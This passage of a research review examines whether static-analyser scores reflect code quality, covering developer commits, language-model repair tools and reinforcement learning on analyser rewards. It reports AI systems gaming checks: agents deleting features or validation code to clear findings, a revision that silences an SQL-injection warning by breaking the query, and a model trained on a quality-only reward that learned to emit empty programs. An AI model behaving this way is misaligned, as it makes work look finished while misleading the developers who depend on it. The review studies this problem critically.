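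The engineers' explanations are more informative than the correlations. When asked about understandability, 22 wanted information that the diagram didn't contain, such as the system's runtime behaviour or requirements. Ten mentioned how clearly the design corresponded to the problem, and five mentioned naming. Twenty-four engineers said that reusability depended on the particular problem. Only five mentioned coupling when asked about reusability, and five when asked about flexibility. More ratings would make the correlations more precise but wouldn't add the missing information to the metrics.

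Evidence on refactorings produced by search is mixed. Simons and colleagues cite an experiment by Barros and Farzat on Apache Ant, an open-source build tool, in which an expert did not find the optimised design any better. *Multi-criteria Code Refactoring using Search-Based Software Engineering* (Ouni, Kessentini and colleagues, 2015) reports a more favourable result from a trial with ten software engineers on a large industrial project, where the proposed refactorings kept the design coherent and needed an acceptable amount of change to the code. The method reused knowledge from refactorings that developers had made in similar contexts, so it drew on some of the human judgement that structural metrics lack. The trial suggests that a search can produce changes that engineers find acceptable, but it doesn't show that a structural metric alone would have done so.

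### Metrics applied to developers' own improvements

Researchers have also tested whether metrics improve when developers set out to improve the code. In *Improving Code*, Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota (2018) searched more than 300 million GitHub commits (recorded code changes) for messages that mentioned cohesion, coupling, complexity or readability. After checking candidates by hand, they kept 1,282 commits, from 986 Java systems, in which the developer clearly wanted to improve one of these properties. They then measured the affected classes before and after each commit.

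| Developer's aim | Commits | Metric | Share of modified classes that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better cohesion | 81 | LCOM5 | 26% |
| | | Similarity of wording between methods | 40% |
| Lower coupling | 493 | Number of other classes a class depends on | 16% |
| | | Number of distinct methods a class calls | 22% |
| Lower complexity | 268 | Sum of the methods' cyclomatic complexities | 13% |
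| Better readability | 440 | Buse and Weimer's model | 28% |
| | | Scalabrino and colleagues' model | 38% |

Each metric improved in fewer than half of the modified classes, and in the rest it often stayed the same. In one commit, a developer replaced unexplained zeros with a constant whose name showed that they meant left alignment. Neither readability model's score changed, because neither model penalises unexplained numbers.

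In another commit, the developer wanted to reduce cyclomatic complexity by splitting up a method of 834 lines. The class gained 42 short methods, each for one kind of statement, and the summed complexity of its methods rose from 25 to 173. Every method counts for at least one, so splitting a long method, a common way of making code manageable, raises the sum. But splitting alone should have added only 42 points, and the published account doesn't explain the other 106.

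The method may explain some of the low shares in the table. When a developer simplifies a class by moving code out of it, the class that receives the code also counts as modified. As a check, Pantiuchina and colleagues examined 300 random commits without a stated quality aim. LCOM5, the number of dependencies and Scalabrino's readability model all changed more favourably in commits that aimed to improve the quality they measure than in the random commits, but the differences were small or negligible. Three other metrics showed no significant difference, and complexity changed more favourably in the random commits. Only three of the seven metrics therefore reflected developers' intentions at all, and they did so too weakly to identify an individual improvement reliably.

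Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Source Code Readability*, studied 548 hand-checked readability improvements from 63 projects. Existing readability models failed to capture these improvements, and Holst and Dobslaw note that the predicted readability sometimes fell after the developer's change. Tools that detect style problems did better, picking up characteristics specific to readability changes. This is one of the more encouraging results for linters, since it suggests that some of their findings correspond to things developers change to make code easier to read.

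Dantas, Rocha and Maia (2023), in *How do Developers Improve Code Readability?*, collected 370 readability improvements from 284 pull requests. SonarQube, a commercial analyser, detected only 26 of them (7%). The researchers counted only SonarQube rules whose descriptions mention readability or a similar word, which may have lowered the figure. Even so, many of the improvements concerned meaning, which an analyser can hardly judge. For example, one developer renamed the variable `endRows` to `existingSplits`.

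Other work found closer agreement. *Do Design Metrics Capture Developers Perception of Quality?* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,245 commits in which developers said they were improving a design property, and concluded that most metrics of the main properties capture this intention. *Research Question and Findings*, a summary of the results, reports that LCOM5, the number of dependencies and the number of outgoing calls moved in the intended direction.

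The choice of commits probably explains part of the difference. AlOmar and colleagues kept only commits in which detection tools had found a recognised refactoring, and they measured only the refactored parts. This removes unrelated edits that could hide an effect, but it also favours changes that structural metrics can detect. Renaming a constant, for example, would hardly affect any of these metrics.

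In *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code* (Trautsch, Erbel and colleagues, 2021), two researchers classified 2,533 commits from 54 Java projects by their messages, and a language model trained on those labels extended the data to 125,482 commits. Commits meant to improve the code's internal quality had a favourable effect on most of the static metrics. However, the comparison group included new features, which usually add code, so commits that only tidy up start with an advantage.

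In the same data, bug fixes tended to add complexity, presumably because a fix often adds a condition for a case that the programmer had overlooked. A search that rejects any rise in complexity would therefore reject many of these fixes. Developers also tidied files that were already smaller and less complex than the others, whereas a search that starts with the worst scores would begin with different files.

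### Why both directions are necessary

The forward test takes changes that raise the score and measures what share of them people consider improvements. The reverse test takes changes that people consider improvements and measures what share of them raise the score. These shares are the score's precision and recall, in the terms used earlier for detecting bad files, and either can be high while the other is low.

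Suppose a search can make 1,000 changes to a program, and developers would welcome 100 of them. A metric that rises for 80 of the welcome changes does very well in the reverse test, with 80%. But if it also rises for 270 of the other 900, a search that keeps every change that raises the metric will keep 350, and developers would welcome only 80 of those, or 23%. A rule against unused imports might improve the score for only five of the 100 welcome changes and for none of the others. It would fail the reverse test with 5%, yet developers would welcome every change that the search keeps.

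SonarQube's 7% therefore shows that its readability rules cover little of what developers do to make code readable, not that fixing its findings makes code worse or has no benefit. The favourable results of AlOmar and Trautsch can't justify using their metrics as targets either, because developers who set out to improve code rarely make the useless changes that an optimiser would find.

The forward test has the opposite limitation. It covers only the changes that a particular search produced, and a stronger search, or a language model that can rewrite whole functions, may find changes that the earlier one never tried. Even if people approve of every change, the test doesn't show which improvements the metric doesn't measure. The reverse test can uncover those omissions, such as the unexplained zeros, but it relies on commit messages, which record what developers hoped to achieve. A developer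 who wrote "reduce complexity" may simply have been responding to an analyser's warning, which would make the metric appear to agree with human judgement more than it does.

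## Language-model fixes made to satisfy an analyser

Unlike a search-based refactoring tool, a language model isn't limited to changes that preserve a program's behaviour, so it can clear more kinds of finding but can also change what the program does. This makes the forward test, which measures how many score-raising changes people welcome, even more important for language models. Researchers at Microsoft ran such a test on more than two thousand fixes.

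### Developers' verdicts on fixes that passed CodeQL

Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023), in *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, describe CORE, a tool that repairs findings in four steps:

1. CodeQL flags a file, and CORE builds a prompt from the code, the warning and the repair that the rule's documentation recommends.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes ten revisions.
3. CodeQL checks the revisions, and CORE discards duplicates and any revision that has a syntax error or still triggers the rule.
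4. GPT-4 compares each remaining revision with the original and rates it from 0 (strong reject) to 3 (strong accept).

Both models date from 2023, and current ones follow instructions far better, so the success rates reflect models of that period. The study is still valuable because people judged every revision that passed the tool.

The researchers took ten Python files for each of 52 CodeQL rules. Of these 520 files, 453 received at least one revision that cleared all the findings, and there were 2,397 such revisions in total. Fifteen Python developers with one to three years' experience reviewed the revisions and rejected 1,321 of them (55%).

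Wadhwa and colleagues don't count the reasons for rejection, but they told reviewers to reject any revision that made unrelated changes, such as renaming variables, optimising a calculation or adding a print statement, even if it also repaired the fault. Reviewers could accept revisions that deleted comments.

Some revisions cleared the finding without repairing the fault. One CodeQL rule flags a class that adds attributes to its parent class but doesn't redefine its equality test. The researchers' example is a dictionary class that also stores a filename and a setting. A proper repair compares the dictionaries' contents and the new attributes. A revision that compares only the new attributes also passes CodeQL, but it treats two dictionaries with different contents as equal if they share a filename and a setting, which the original code did not do.

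The 55% probably overstates the share of harmful revisions, because the researchers told reviewers to reject anything they were unsure about. For example, one rule requires replacing a blanket import with a list of the names needed, and it is hard to tell whether the list is complete in a long file. Only one developer judged each revision, though one researcher checked the labels afterwards. GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote nine of the ten revisions at settings that increase variety, which may have produced more odd revisions than normal use would.

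Ten attempts per file also gave the tool more chances to succeed. The developers accepted at least one revision for 320 of the 453 files (71%). A developer who reviews all the candidates can benefit from the extra attempts, but a program that keeps any revision that passes CodeQL can't identify the one the developer would choose.

GPT-4's ratings were meant to solve this problem, and the researchers gave it the same criteria as the reviewers.

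| GPT-4's rating | Revisions | Accepted by developers | Rejected by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong accept | 1,756 | 921 (52%) | 835 (48%) |
| Weak accept | 228 | 83 (36%) | 145 (64%) |
| Weak or strong reject | 413 | 72 (17%) | 341 (83%) |
| All | 2,397 | 1,076 (45%) | 1,321 (55%) |

Dropping the revisions that GPT-4 rejected removes 341 (26%) of the 1,321 that developers rejected, but also 72 that they accepted. The acceptance rate rises only from 45% to 51%, because GPT-4 gave its top rating to 63% of the revisions that developers rejected. GPT-4 rates the accepted revision higher in about 62% of random pairs of one accepted and one rejected revision, counting ties as half. A low rating was therefore a useful warning, but a high one was weak evidence that developers would accept the revision.

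CORE also used SonarQube on Java code. It produced a revision that passed both SonarQube and GPT-4 for 371 of 483 files, almost as many as the 378 repaired by Sorald, a tool with a hand-written transformation for each rule. No developers reviewed the Java revisions, so the comparison relies only on automatic checks.

### Ten rounds of feedback from Bandit and Pylint

CORE makes one attempt at each finding, generating several candidate fixes. But in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), Blyth, Licorish and colleagues returned findings to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for up to ten rounds. GPT-4o first wrote solutions to the 470 tasks in PythonSecurityEval, a benchmark of security-sensitive Python problems. In each round, a script marked some of the findings in the code, and GPT-4o wrote a new version.

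The loop gave each version a penalty of 10 to 30 points for each Bandit finding, depending on severity, and 3 points for each Pylint finding. A probable bug reported by Pylint therefore added no more to the penalty than a missing docstring, although Pylint's own formula gives the bug more weight. The loop always ranked a version that passed the tests above one that failed, and otherwise ranked versions by lowest penalty.

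Blyth and colleagues tried several settings for the number of findings to return per round. With five, the results were:

| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a security finding from Bandit | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| With a Pylint convention finding | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| With a Pylint warning | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| With a Pylint refactoring finding | 13.1% | 1.3% |
| With a Pylint error | 20.6% | 13.6% |
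| Passing all tests | 37.2% | 47.5% |

In their summary, the researchers report that security issues fell from over 40% to 13%, readability violations from over 80% to 11%, and reliability warnings from over 50% to 11%. These are the best results for each category, each from a different setting, but every setting produced large reductions.

There is much less evidence that the code improved in other respects. No developer rated it, and the results tables contain only figures from Bandit, Pylint and the tests. "Readability" in this study means Pylint's convention messages. GPT-4o cleared 89% of the missing-docstring findings for functions, but nobody checked whether the docstrings were informative. Badly styled names were the most common finding left at the end. The loop beat best-of-n selection only on the analysers' counts when Kadam re-tested it on newer models.

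The pass rate rose by about ten points, an improvement on a measure other than analyser findings. However, when a program failed its tests, the script also added the error messages to later prompts, so the analysers may not have caused the rise.

More than half of the programs still failed at the end. The loop would have kept any passing version, so GPT-4o cannot have written one for any of these programs. With no passing version for the correctness gate to preserve, the penalty alone determined which version was kept. Some of these failures may be due to the benchmark, since Kadam notes that its creators found it hard to write unit tests for such tasks.

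One of the paper's own examples shows how a finding can disappear because the code no longer works. The original function counts the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies. Bandit warns that inserting the name directly into the query could allow an SQL injection, an attack in which someone smuggles commands into a database query. GPT-4o changed the query as follows:

```python
# Original: Bandit reports a possible SQL injection
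query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
cursor.execute(query)

# Revision: the finding is gone
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder, the standard protection against injection. But in SQLite, the database used here, a placeholder can stand only for a value, such as a customer's number, not for a table name, so the revised query is a syntax error. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns `None`, whatever table the caller asks for.

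Blyth and colleagues present the revision as resolving two findings and don't mention this fault. A reviewer who knew SQLite would reject the revision and might suggest checking the name against a list of the database's tables before inserting it into the query. Bandit would probably still flag that safe version, because its rule matches queries built from strings regardless of earlier checks, so the broken version would score better on findings alone.

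Fewer findings also don't guarantee better scores on other automatic measures. *REFINE* (2026) tested a refactoring system built from several language-model agents. The system reduced code smells, which are recognised signs of poor design, with all three model configurations. But changes in maintainability, testability, Halstead effort and cohesion were mixed, adverse or non-significant, depending on the model and the program. These metrics have their own weaknesses, so the results are only limited evidence about quality, but they show that the improvement was largely confined to what the system targeted.

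### Deleting the code that contains the finding

The quickest way to clear a finding is often to delete the code that causes it. Kadam mentions the case of deleted code with a perfect maintainability score only briefly in his review and gives no reference. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often current coding agents delete code to clear a finding.

She prepared 25 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) for ten open-source projects. Each added a small feature with at least one planted defect. Most of the 31 defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on importing code from one layer of the program into another. Three Claude models of different sizes, running as coding agents, each worked on every pull request five times in each of three settings. In the first, the agent reviewed the changes and repaired any problems without help. In the second, it received findings from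 CodeAssure, a commercial checker, each with a location and a repair goal. In the third, CodeAssure also reported when the agent removed a file that the pull request had added.

The table counts a run as "removed" if the defect disappeared because the agent deleted or emptied such a file. In two pull requests the feature was itself a renaming, and runs that eliminated the defect by reversing it also count as "removed". A run counts as a sound repair only if the defect is gone, the code compiles and the feature is still there.

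| Model | Setting | Feature removed (of 125 runs) | Defect gone | Sound repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | Alone | 13 | 38% | 26% |
| | Findings | 19 | 86% | 54% |
| | Findings and deletion check | 7 | 91% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | Alone | 31 | 72% | 46% |
| | Findings | 29 | 97% | 70% |
| | Findings and deletion check | 2 | 96% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | Alone | 44 | 80% | 45% |
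| | Findings | 17 | 100% | 85% |
| | Findings and deletion check | 0 | 100% | 93% |

The agents often deleted features even when they worked alone, so the checker didn't create this tendency. Receiving the findings made sound repairs much more common for every model. But a score based on findings would match the "defect gone" column, which overstates the success of the agents that received only findings by 15 to 32 percentage points. It would also rank Fable above Sonnet when both worked alone, although they made about the same number of sound repairs.

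The deletion check detects only missing or empty files, so it misses code that an agent removes from inside a file. In two Python pull requests, a validator (code that checks incoming data) broke a layering rule. In 21 runs across the study, eight of them with the deletion check on, the agent satisfied the rule by deleting the validator but keeping the file.

Findings can also make an agent overlook problems it would otherwise notice. In one pull request, a change to a function broke four calls to it, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs with findings and the deletion check, Haiku repaired only the reported call. Working alone, it repaired the defect in all five runs.

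Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, and her team also wrote the program that scored the runs, so an independent replication would be valuable. The conditions also favoured the checker because every planted defect was worth repairing, while many findings from an ordinary linter are trivial or disputed. On five additional pull requests without defects, CodeAssure reported nothing to repair and the agents left the code alone. Agents asked to review the same changes without help edited the code in most runs, though the different instructions may partly explain this.

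### What a correctness gate catches and misses

Tests would catch some of these failures. In the SQL example, a correctness gate would reject the revision if a test counted the rows of a real table. It would accept the revision if the only test checked how the function handles a missing database, because returning `None` is correct in that case. Tests may also still pass after an agent deletes a feature that a pull request has just added, because existing tests rarely cover new features. Wynter's agents couldn't run tests, and her final check confirmed that the code compiled but didn't run the projects' tests.

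*LintEval* (2026), a benchmark for repairing linter findings, measures the net reduction in findings (those cleared minus any new ones) only in files that still pass their tests. A model therefore gets no credit for findings it clears by breaking a file. But a model that clears ten findings in each of 100 files gets the same average reduction as one that does so in 50 and breaks the other 50, so the average is informative only alongside the pass rate.

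Security is especially hard to test because protective code often has no effect on ordinary inputs. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to such code when a model repeatedly revises a program.

The researchers wrote 24 programs in Python and Java, each with 5 to 20 test cases, for tasks such as checking logins and handling file paths. A model revised each program over ten rounds to add features, improve speed, strengthen security or follow a vague request. Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for known dangerous patterns, counted the vulnerabilities. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked for weaknesses that Semgrep can't detect, such as missing checks. In the comparison of gates, GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, made the revisions.

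| Gate after each round | Sequences with more serious Semgrep findings at the end | Sequences with more hidden weaknesses at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system, which also protects security code | 0% | 2.1% |

Three examples illustrate the hidden weaknesses. When asked to simplify a program, the model deleted the function that validated user input, and Semgrep reported nothing because the database queries still used placeholders. When asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded errors. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a path that skipped the permission check. In each case, the model was following a user's request, and the analyser was only used to check the result, which it passed.

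The evidence that the Semgrep gate made matters worse is weak. All the percentages fit 96 sequences per gate, the number each model completed in the study's main experiment, which would mean that hidden weaknesses increased in 12 sequences without a gate and in 20 with Semgrep. If the sequences were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as a sign of safety and attempted larger changes. But the model changed slightly fewer lines in total with Semgrep (71,348) than without a gate (71,998), and hidden weaknesses increased even more often with the gate that used only tests.

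In the experiment, no sequence with the Semgrep gate ended with more serious Semgrep findings, but in about a fifth of these sequences the reviewing model found more hidden weaknesses than before. That model could be wrong, and no security expert checked its judgements, but the deletion of the validation function is easy to verify by reading the code.

The full system reduced the rate to 2.1% by listing the code that protects the program, such as validation functions and permission checks, and rejecting revisions that removed it. It also limited how many lines a revision could change. With these extra checks, the system completed only 77% of the requested revisions, compared with all of them without a gate. The checks also protect only code that the system identifies as security code, which it does partly by looking for names that begin with words such as "validate".

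Even a perfect test suite would have accepted some of the revisions CORE's reviewers rejected. Renaming a variable for no reason doesn't change what a program does, but it gives the reviewer more to read and can make the code harder for colleagues to recognise. Limiting the number of changed lines discourages such edits, though it can also block a larger repair the code needs.

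## A model trained on an analyser score and judged by blinded raters

Researchers who train models to write better code seldom check the outcome with an independent measure. Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any aspect of quality besides the one they targeted. Several of the gains he highlights were also measured with the same tools that supplied the training signal.

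In an experiment published in June 2025, Robeyns and Aitchison trained small language models with a reward based partly on static analysis. In nearly four out of five paired comparisons, experts preferred the resulting code to code from a model trained without that part of the reward. This is the most direct evidence so far that raising an analyser score can produce code that people judge better.

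### Problems with faults to repair

The models were given existing code to improve. Each of the 200 synthetic problems had a description, a poor first solution, an ideal solution and a set of unit tests. The problems belonged to 25 categories, such as removing duplication, simplifying conditions, handling missing values and renaming variables.

One problem in the "redundant work" category gives a list of tasks, each with a category and a priority, and a list of operations that change the priority of a whole category. The program has to add up the final priorities. The first solution computes an MD5 hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of every category name, although it could compare the names directly. It also writes each operation to a log file that it never closes, and searches a list from the beginning for every task. A dictionary of categories and their priorities would replace most of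 this code.

Analysers can detect some of these faults. Bandit warns about MD5 because the algorithm is no longer secure, and Pylint flags files that a program opens without ensuring they will be closed. Neither tool flags the slow search. A model that deletes the hash clears Bandit's warning, although the hash's real fault is that it serves no purpose. Such problems, like the defects Wynter planted, favour the analyser because a larger share of what it flags is worth fixing than in ordinary code.

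### The score and the reward

Robeyns and Aitchison built a library that measures several aspects of Python code quality. Besides Pylint and Bandit, the tools they cite for it include Mypy (type checking), Vulture (unused code), Radon and Xenon (complexity), and Safety (dependencies with known vulnerabilities).

Each finding has a weight of 0.5, 1, 2.5, 5 or 10, depending on its severity. If W is the sum of the weights, the quality score is

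quality = 1/(1 + W)

A program without findings scores 1, and one finding of the lowest severity reduces the score to 0.667. The score doesn't depend on the number of statements, so the padding that raises a Pylint score has no effect here. The score also never reaches zero, so a worse program can always score lower than a bad one.

Removing a given finding raises the score most when it is the only one left. Removing a lowest-severity finding adds 0.333 if the program has no others, but only 0.015 if the other findings have a total weight of 4.5. In a program with one finding of the highest severity and one of the lowest, removing the severe one adds 0.58, compared with 0.004 for the minor one. Training on the score therefore favours repairing severe faults first and removing the last findings from programs that are already nearly clean.

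The full reward adds quality to two other components, each between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Format measures whether the answer is in the required form, and correctness depends on the unit test results. The table shows the reward for some hypothetical programs, all of which meet the format requirement.

| Program | Correctness | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
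| Correct, no findings | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, one finding of weight 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.83 |
| Correct, one finding of weight 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fails every test, no findings | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Correct, one finding of weight 2.5 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.64 |

A clean program that fails every test thus gets a higher reward than a correct program with a single finding of medium severity. The two rewards are equal when the correct program's findings have a total weight of 1.5, such as three findings of the lowest severity. Blyth's loop, by contrast, ranked any program that passed the tests above any that failed.

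Robeyns and Aitchison trained with GRPO, which compares each solution only with others to the same problem. Once a model reliably gets the format right, the format reward is the same for the whole group and no longer affects training. If every solution also fails all the tests, the correctness reward is the same too, and the quality reward alone determines which solutions the training reinforces. This should happen most often with weak models.

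### Correctness with and without the quality reward

Robeyns and Aitchison used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, which has three billion parameters, and small models from Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 families. They compared training with the quality component to training without it. Training without it is a better control than the untrained model, because reinforcement learning on tests and format can change a model's style by itself.

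Adding the quality component raised the quality score. Correctness rose from 0.567 to 0.690 for Qwen but fell by more than a quarter for OLMo, from 0.305 to 0.217, although Robeyns and Aitchison report that the quality gain did not come at the expense of correctness.

The reward formula may explain this. A fall of 0.088 in correctness lowers OLMo's reward by only 0.026, and a rise of 0.053 in quality offsets that. OLMo also started out correct much less often than Qwen, so it probably had more problems on which every attempt failed and only quality distinguished the attempts.

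Chance may also have contributed to OLMo's drop in correctness. If the evaluation had covered 200 problems, each either solved or unsolved, the drop would be about two standard errors, and with fewer problems it would be even less certain. But the best estimate is still a substantial loss, and a result this uncertain can't show that training on the score preserves correctness.

The published totals don't help settle the matter. Under the stated formula, the OLMo control's components imply a total reward of at least 0.487, but the results table gives 0.410. Leaving out the quality component doesn't explain the difference, because format and correctness together could contribute at most 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.305, or about 0.29. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the separate quality and correctness figures are a safer guide than the total.

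### The size of the gain

The reported rise in quality is 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score depends so strongly on the last finding that many changes in the code could produce this rise. The table assumes that each affected program had exactly one finding before training and none afterwards, and that the reported rise is a plain average over programs.

| Weight of the finding | Score before | Gain from removing it | Share of programs that must lose one for a rise of 0.112 |
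|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 2.5 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 12% |

The average would rise by 0.112 if about a third of the programs each lost one trivial finding, such as an unused import, or if one program in eight lost a serious security fault. The average alone therefore doesn't show which kind of improvement occurred.

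The calculation would change if Robeyns and Aitchison averaged differently. For example, if they counted programs that the library could not analyse as zero, some of the rise might come from a fall in the number of such programs. Even so, the table shows that a modest amount of tidying would be enough to produce the published gain, without any deep change in how the model writes.

### What the experts compared

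For the human test, Robeyns and Aitchison paired programs from the two Qwen models, one trained with the quality component and one without. The experts did not know which model had written which program. In 159 comparisons, they preferred the quality-trained model's program 78.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

The experts preferred the quality-trained model's program 78.6% of the time, far above the 50% expected if the extra reward had made no difference to them. A metric with a correlation of 0.29 would pick the preferred program from a random pair 59% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the quality-trained model's program need not have had the better analyser score in every pair.

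Robeyns and Aitchison also published several examples of code from the two models. In one, the program adds up the prices of the items on a shopping list that appear in a catalogue. The loops differ as follows (the comments are explanatory additions):

```python
# Trained without the quality reward
item_found_in_catalog = False        # nothing ever reads this
if item in price_catalog:
    item_found_in_catalog = True     # or this
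    price = price_catalog[item]      # used once, on the next line
    total_cost += price

# Trained with the quality reward
if item in price_catalog:
    total_cost += price_catalog[item]
```

The first program also imports a module it doesn't use. Both programs calculate the same total, and hardly any developer would choose the first. Pylint has rules against unused imports and variables, so it flags the same things a reader would object to.

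In a second example, the program must count inversions, which are pairs of numbers in the wrong order, and recommend one of two sorting methods depending on whether the count exceeds a threshold. The program from the model trained without the quality reward sorts the list before counting, so it always finds zero inversions. For the list 3, 1, 2 and a threshold of 1, it recommends insertion sort, but the list has two inversions, so it should recommend quicksort. The quality-trained model's program counts correctly. However, it also calculates an MD5 hash of the data, which would trigger a Bandit warning, and never uses the hash, which would trigger Pylint's rule on unused variables. Judged only on analyser findings, this program may well score worse than the incorrect one.

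In a third example, the program multiplies a list of numbers and reports an overflow if the product exceeds a million. The quality-trained model gives the limit a name, whereas the other model writes the number out twice in two different notations. The quality-trained model also adds type annotations, but one wrongly declares that the function returns an integer, when on overflow it returns text. Mypy would report this as an error. Its program also imports Python's `math` module without using it, a simple fault that training had not eliminated.

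In these examples, the experts had several reasons to prefer the quality-trained model's code. Some programs were free of clutter, one had a better-named constant, and one gave the right answer where its counterpart did not. Authors choose such examples to illustrate their results, so the examples don't show how common each kind of change was.

### Other explanations for the preference

Correctness is the easiest of these reasons to quantify. The quality-trained Qwen model was correct more often, so experts who noticed bugs would have preferred it even if both models wrote equally readable code. Suppose that the correctness scores are the shares of programs that work, that experts always choose the working program when only one of the two works, and that they otherwise choose at random. The expected preference is then

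1/2 + (0.690 − 0.567)/2 = 0.56

or 56%. Under these assumptions, correctness explains only a small part of the result. It could explain more if the scores record the share of tests passed, since many pairs might then differ slightly in how well they work. But experts reading code are unlikely to spot every such difference.

Visible style is harder to rule out. Blinding hid which model had written a program, but not the features that the library rewards, such as type annotations and the absence of unused imports. An expert could have taken these features as signs of careful work, but a model can produce them without care, as the false annotation shows. An expert who skims that function might give it credit just for having annotations.

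The experts' preference is still reasonable, because unused imports and variables are clutter. But the experts recorded only which program they preferred, not by how much. If two programs are identical except for one unused import, every expert may choose the cleaner one, even though the import would waste a few seconds of the next developer's time at most. A share of 78.6% could therefore reflect either a large improvement in the code or a small improvement in most pairs. The modest rise in the quality score fits the second possibility at least as well as the first.

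The confidence interval is probably too narrow. It matches what the standard Wilson formula gives for 125 successes in 159 independent trials. But one expert's judgements are not independent, because an expert who likes annotations will tend to favour them every time. Several comparisons may also have come from the same problem. Robeyns and Aitchison report neither the number of experts nor how they dealt with this dependence.

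Statisticians allow for it by calculating how many independent comparisons would carry the same information. If each expert made m comparisons and any two judgements by the same expert correlate at ρ, the effective number of comparisons is

159/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If five experts each made about 32 comparisons, with a correlation of 0.1 between comparisons by the same expert, the 159 comparisons carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. The interval then runs from about 64% to 89%, and it would include 50% only if the effective number fell below 12. These experts' preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But if there were only two or three experts, no formula could show whether developers in general share their preference.

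The setting also limits how far the result extends. All the code in the published examples consists of a single short function named `solution`, so the experts could hardly judge how a program divides its work among modules or fits into a larger project. They only read the code, whereas developers who maintain software also have to change it. They saw only Qwen's output. No one judged the code from OLMo, which lost correctness and was the model most likely to reveal a conflict between the analyser's scores and readers' judgements.

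The experiment nevertheless rules out the strong sceptical view that training on an analyser score teaches a model only tricks that satisfy the analyser. Such tricks would give experts no reason to prefer the model's code and might well make them dislike it, but they preferred it by a wide margin, and the difference in correctness is too small to explain this easily. The result holds for at least one small model, with static analysis supplying half the reward. It remains unclear whether the deeper rules or the simple ones about clutter produced the improvement, but the distinction matters little to a team that wants less clutter.

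### Related experiments since 2025

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication or a detailed reply. Other researchers have used linters in rewards, but with different designs. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) describes a framework whose reward has four components, one based on findings from Ruff. The framework distributes the reward over a program's tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes one at a time) instead of assigning a single score at the end.

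The nearest later comparison with human ratings comes from Kadam, who trained two Gemma models with a reward for passing tests and having no analyser findings. Raters scored the models' code only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale than code chosen by best-of-n, with a margin of error of about 0.26. This doesn't contradict the Bristol result, because Kadam's baseline was much harder to beat. It already used an analyser to choose among several solutions, whereas Robeyns and Aitchison's control model had no help from an analyser.

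The models also differ in how many faults their code contains. Across the thirteen models that Kadam tested without any special technique, the more capable ones left fewer maintainability findings per thousand lines. Qwen 2.5 3B still imported modules it never used, so there was plenty for even simple rules to correct. A reward that removes such faults improves a model's code less if the model rarely makes them, and the remaining findings are more likely to be ones that developers would dispute.

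## Training on analyser rewards with and without a correctness reward

In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), Robeyns and Aitchison trained a model on unit tests as well as analyser feedback, and blinded experts preferred its code. Other researchers have trained models on analyser feedback alone, so the reward did not depend on whether the programs did their job. One of these models learned to write empty programs, others lost little correctness, and one solved more problems than the same model trained on tests.

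### Rewards that an empty program can earn

The empty programs come from early work on REAL, a training method that Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, propose for improving security and maintainability. For security, they wrote a detector that covers 18 types of weakness. It looks for SQL injection in four steps:

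1. It rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes each value easy to follow.
2. It marks the places where a user's input enters the program and the calls that send a query to the database.
3. It follows the program's possible paths from those inputs to those calls.
4. It reports a vulnerability if an input can reach the database without a safeguard that the detector recognises, such as a placeholder in the query.

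Yao and colleagues used Mypy for maintainability. It reports missing annotations, conflicting types and similar faults. They also regard consistent naming as part of maintainability, but Mypy doesn't check whether names are consistent.

The quality reward is 1 if the check finds nothing and 0 otherwise. REAL combines it with unit tests:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Yao and colleagues describe the reward as an average of the two parts, so α is 0.5. A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead.

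When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone on PurpleLLaMA, a set of security tasks from Meta, the model learned to produce empty code or comments. The reward only penalises faults, and an empty program has no path from a user's input to a database and no unannotated functions. It also runs without an error, so it avoids the −1 penalty and scores 1, the maximum. Yao and colleagues give no figures for this collapse, but they mention it as their reason for adding tests.

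The same pressure can favour shorter programs, not only empty ones. Suppose each line independently has a 2% chance of causing a finding. A program of n lines then has no findings with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 100% for an empty program, 82% for 10 lines and 36% for 50. A model can therefore raise its average reward by writing fewer lines, even if the lines are no better.

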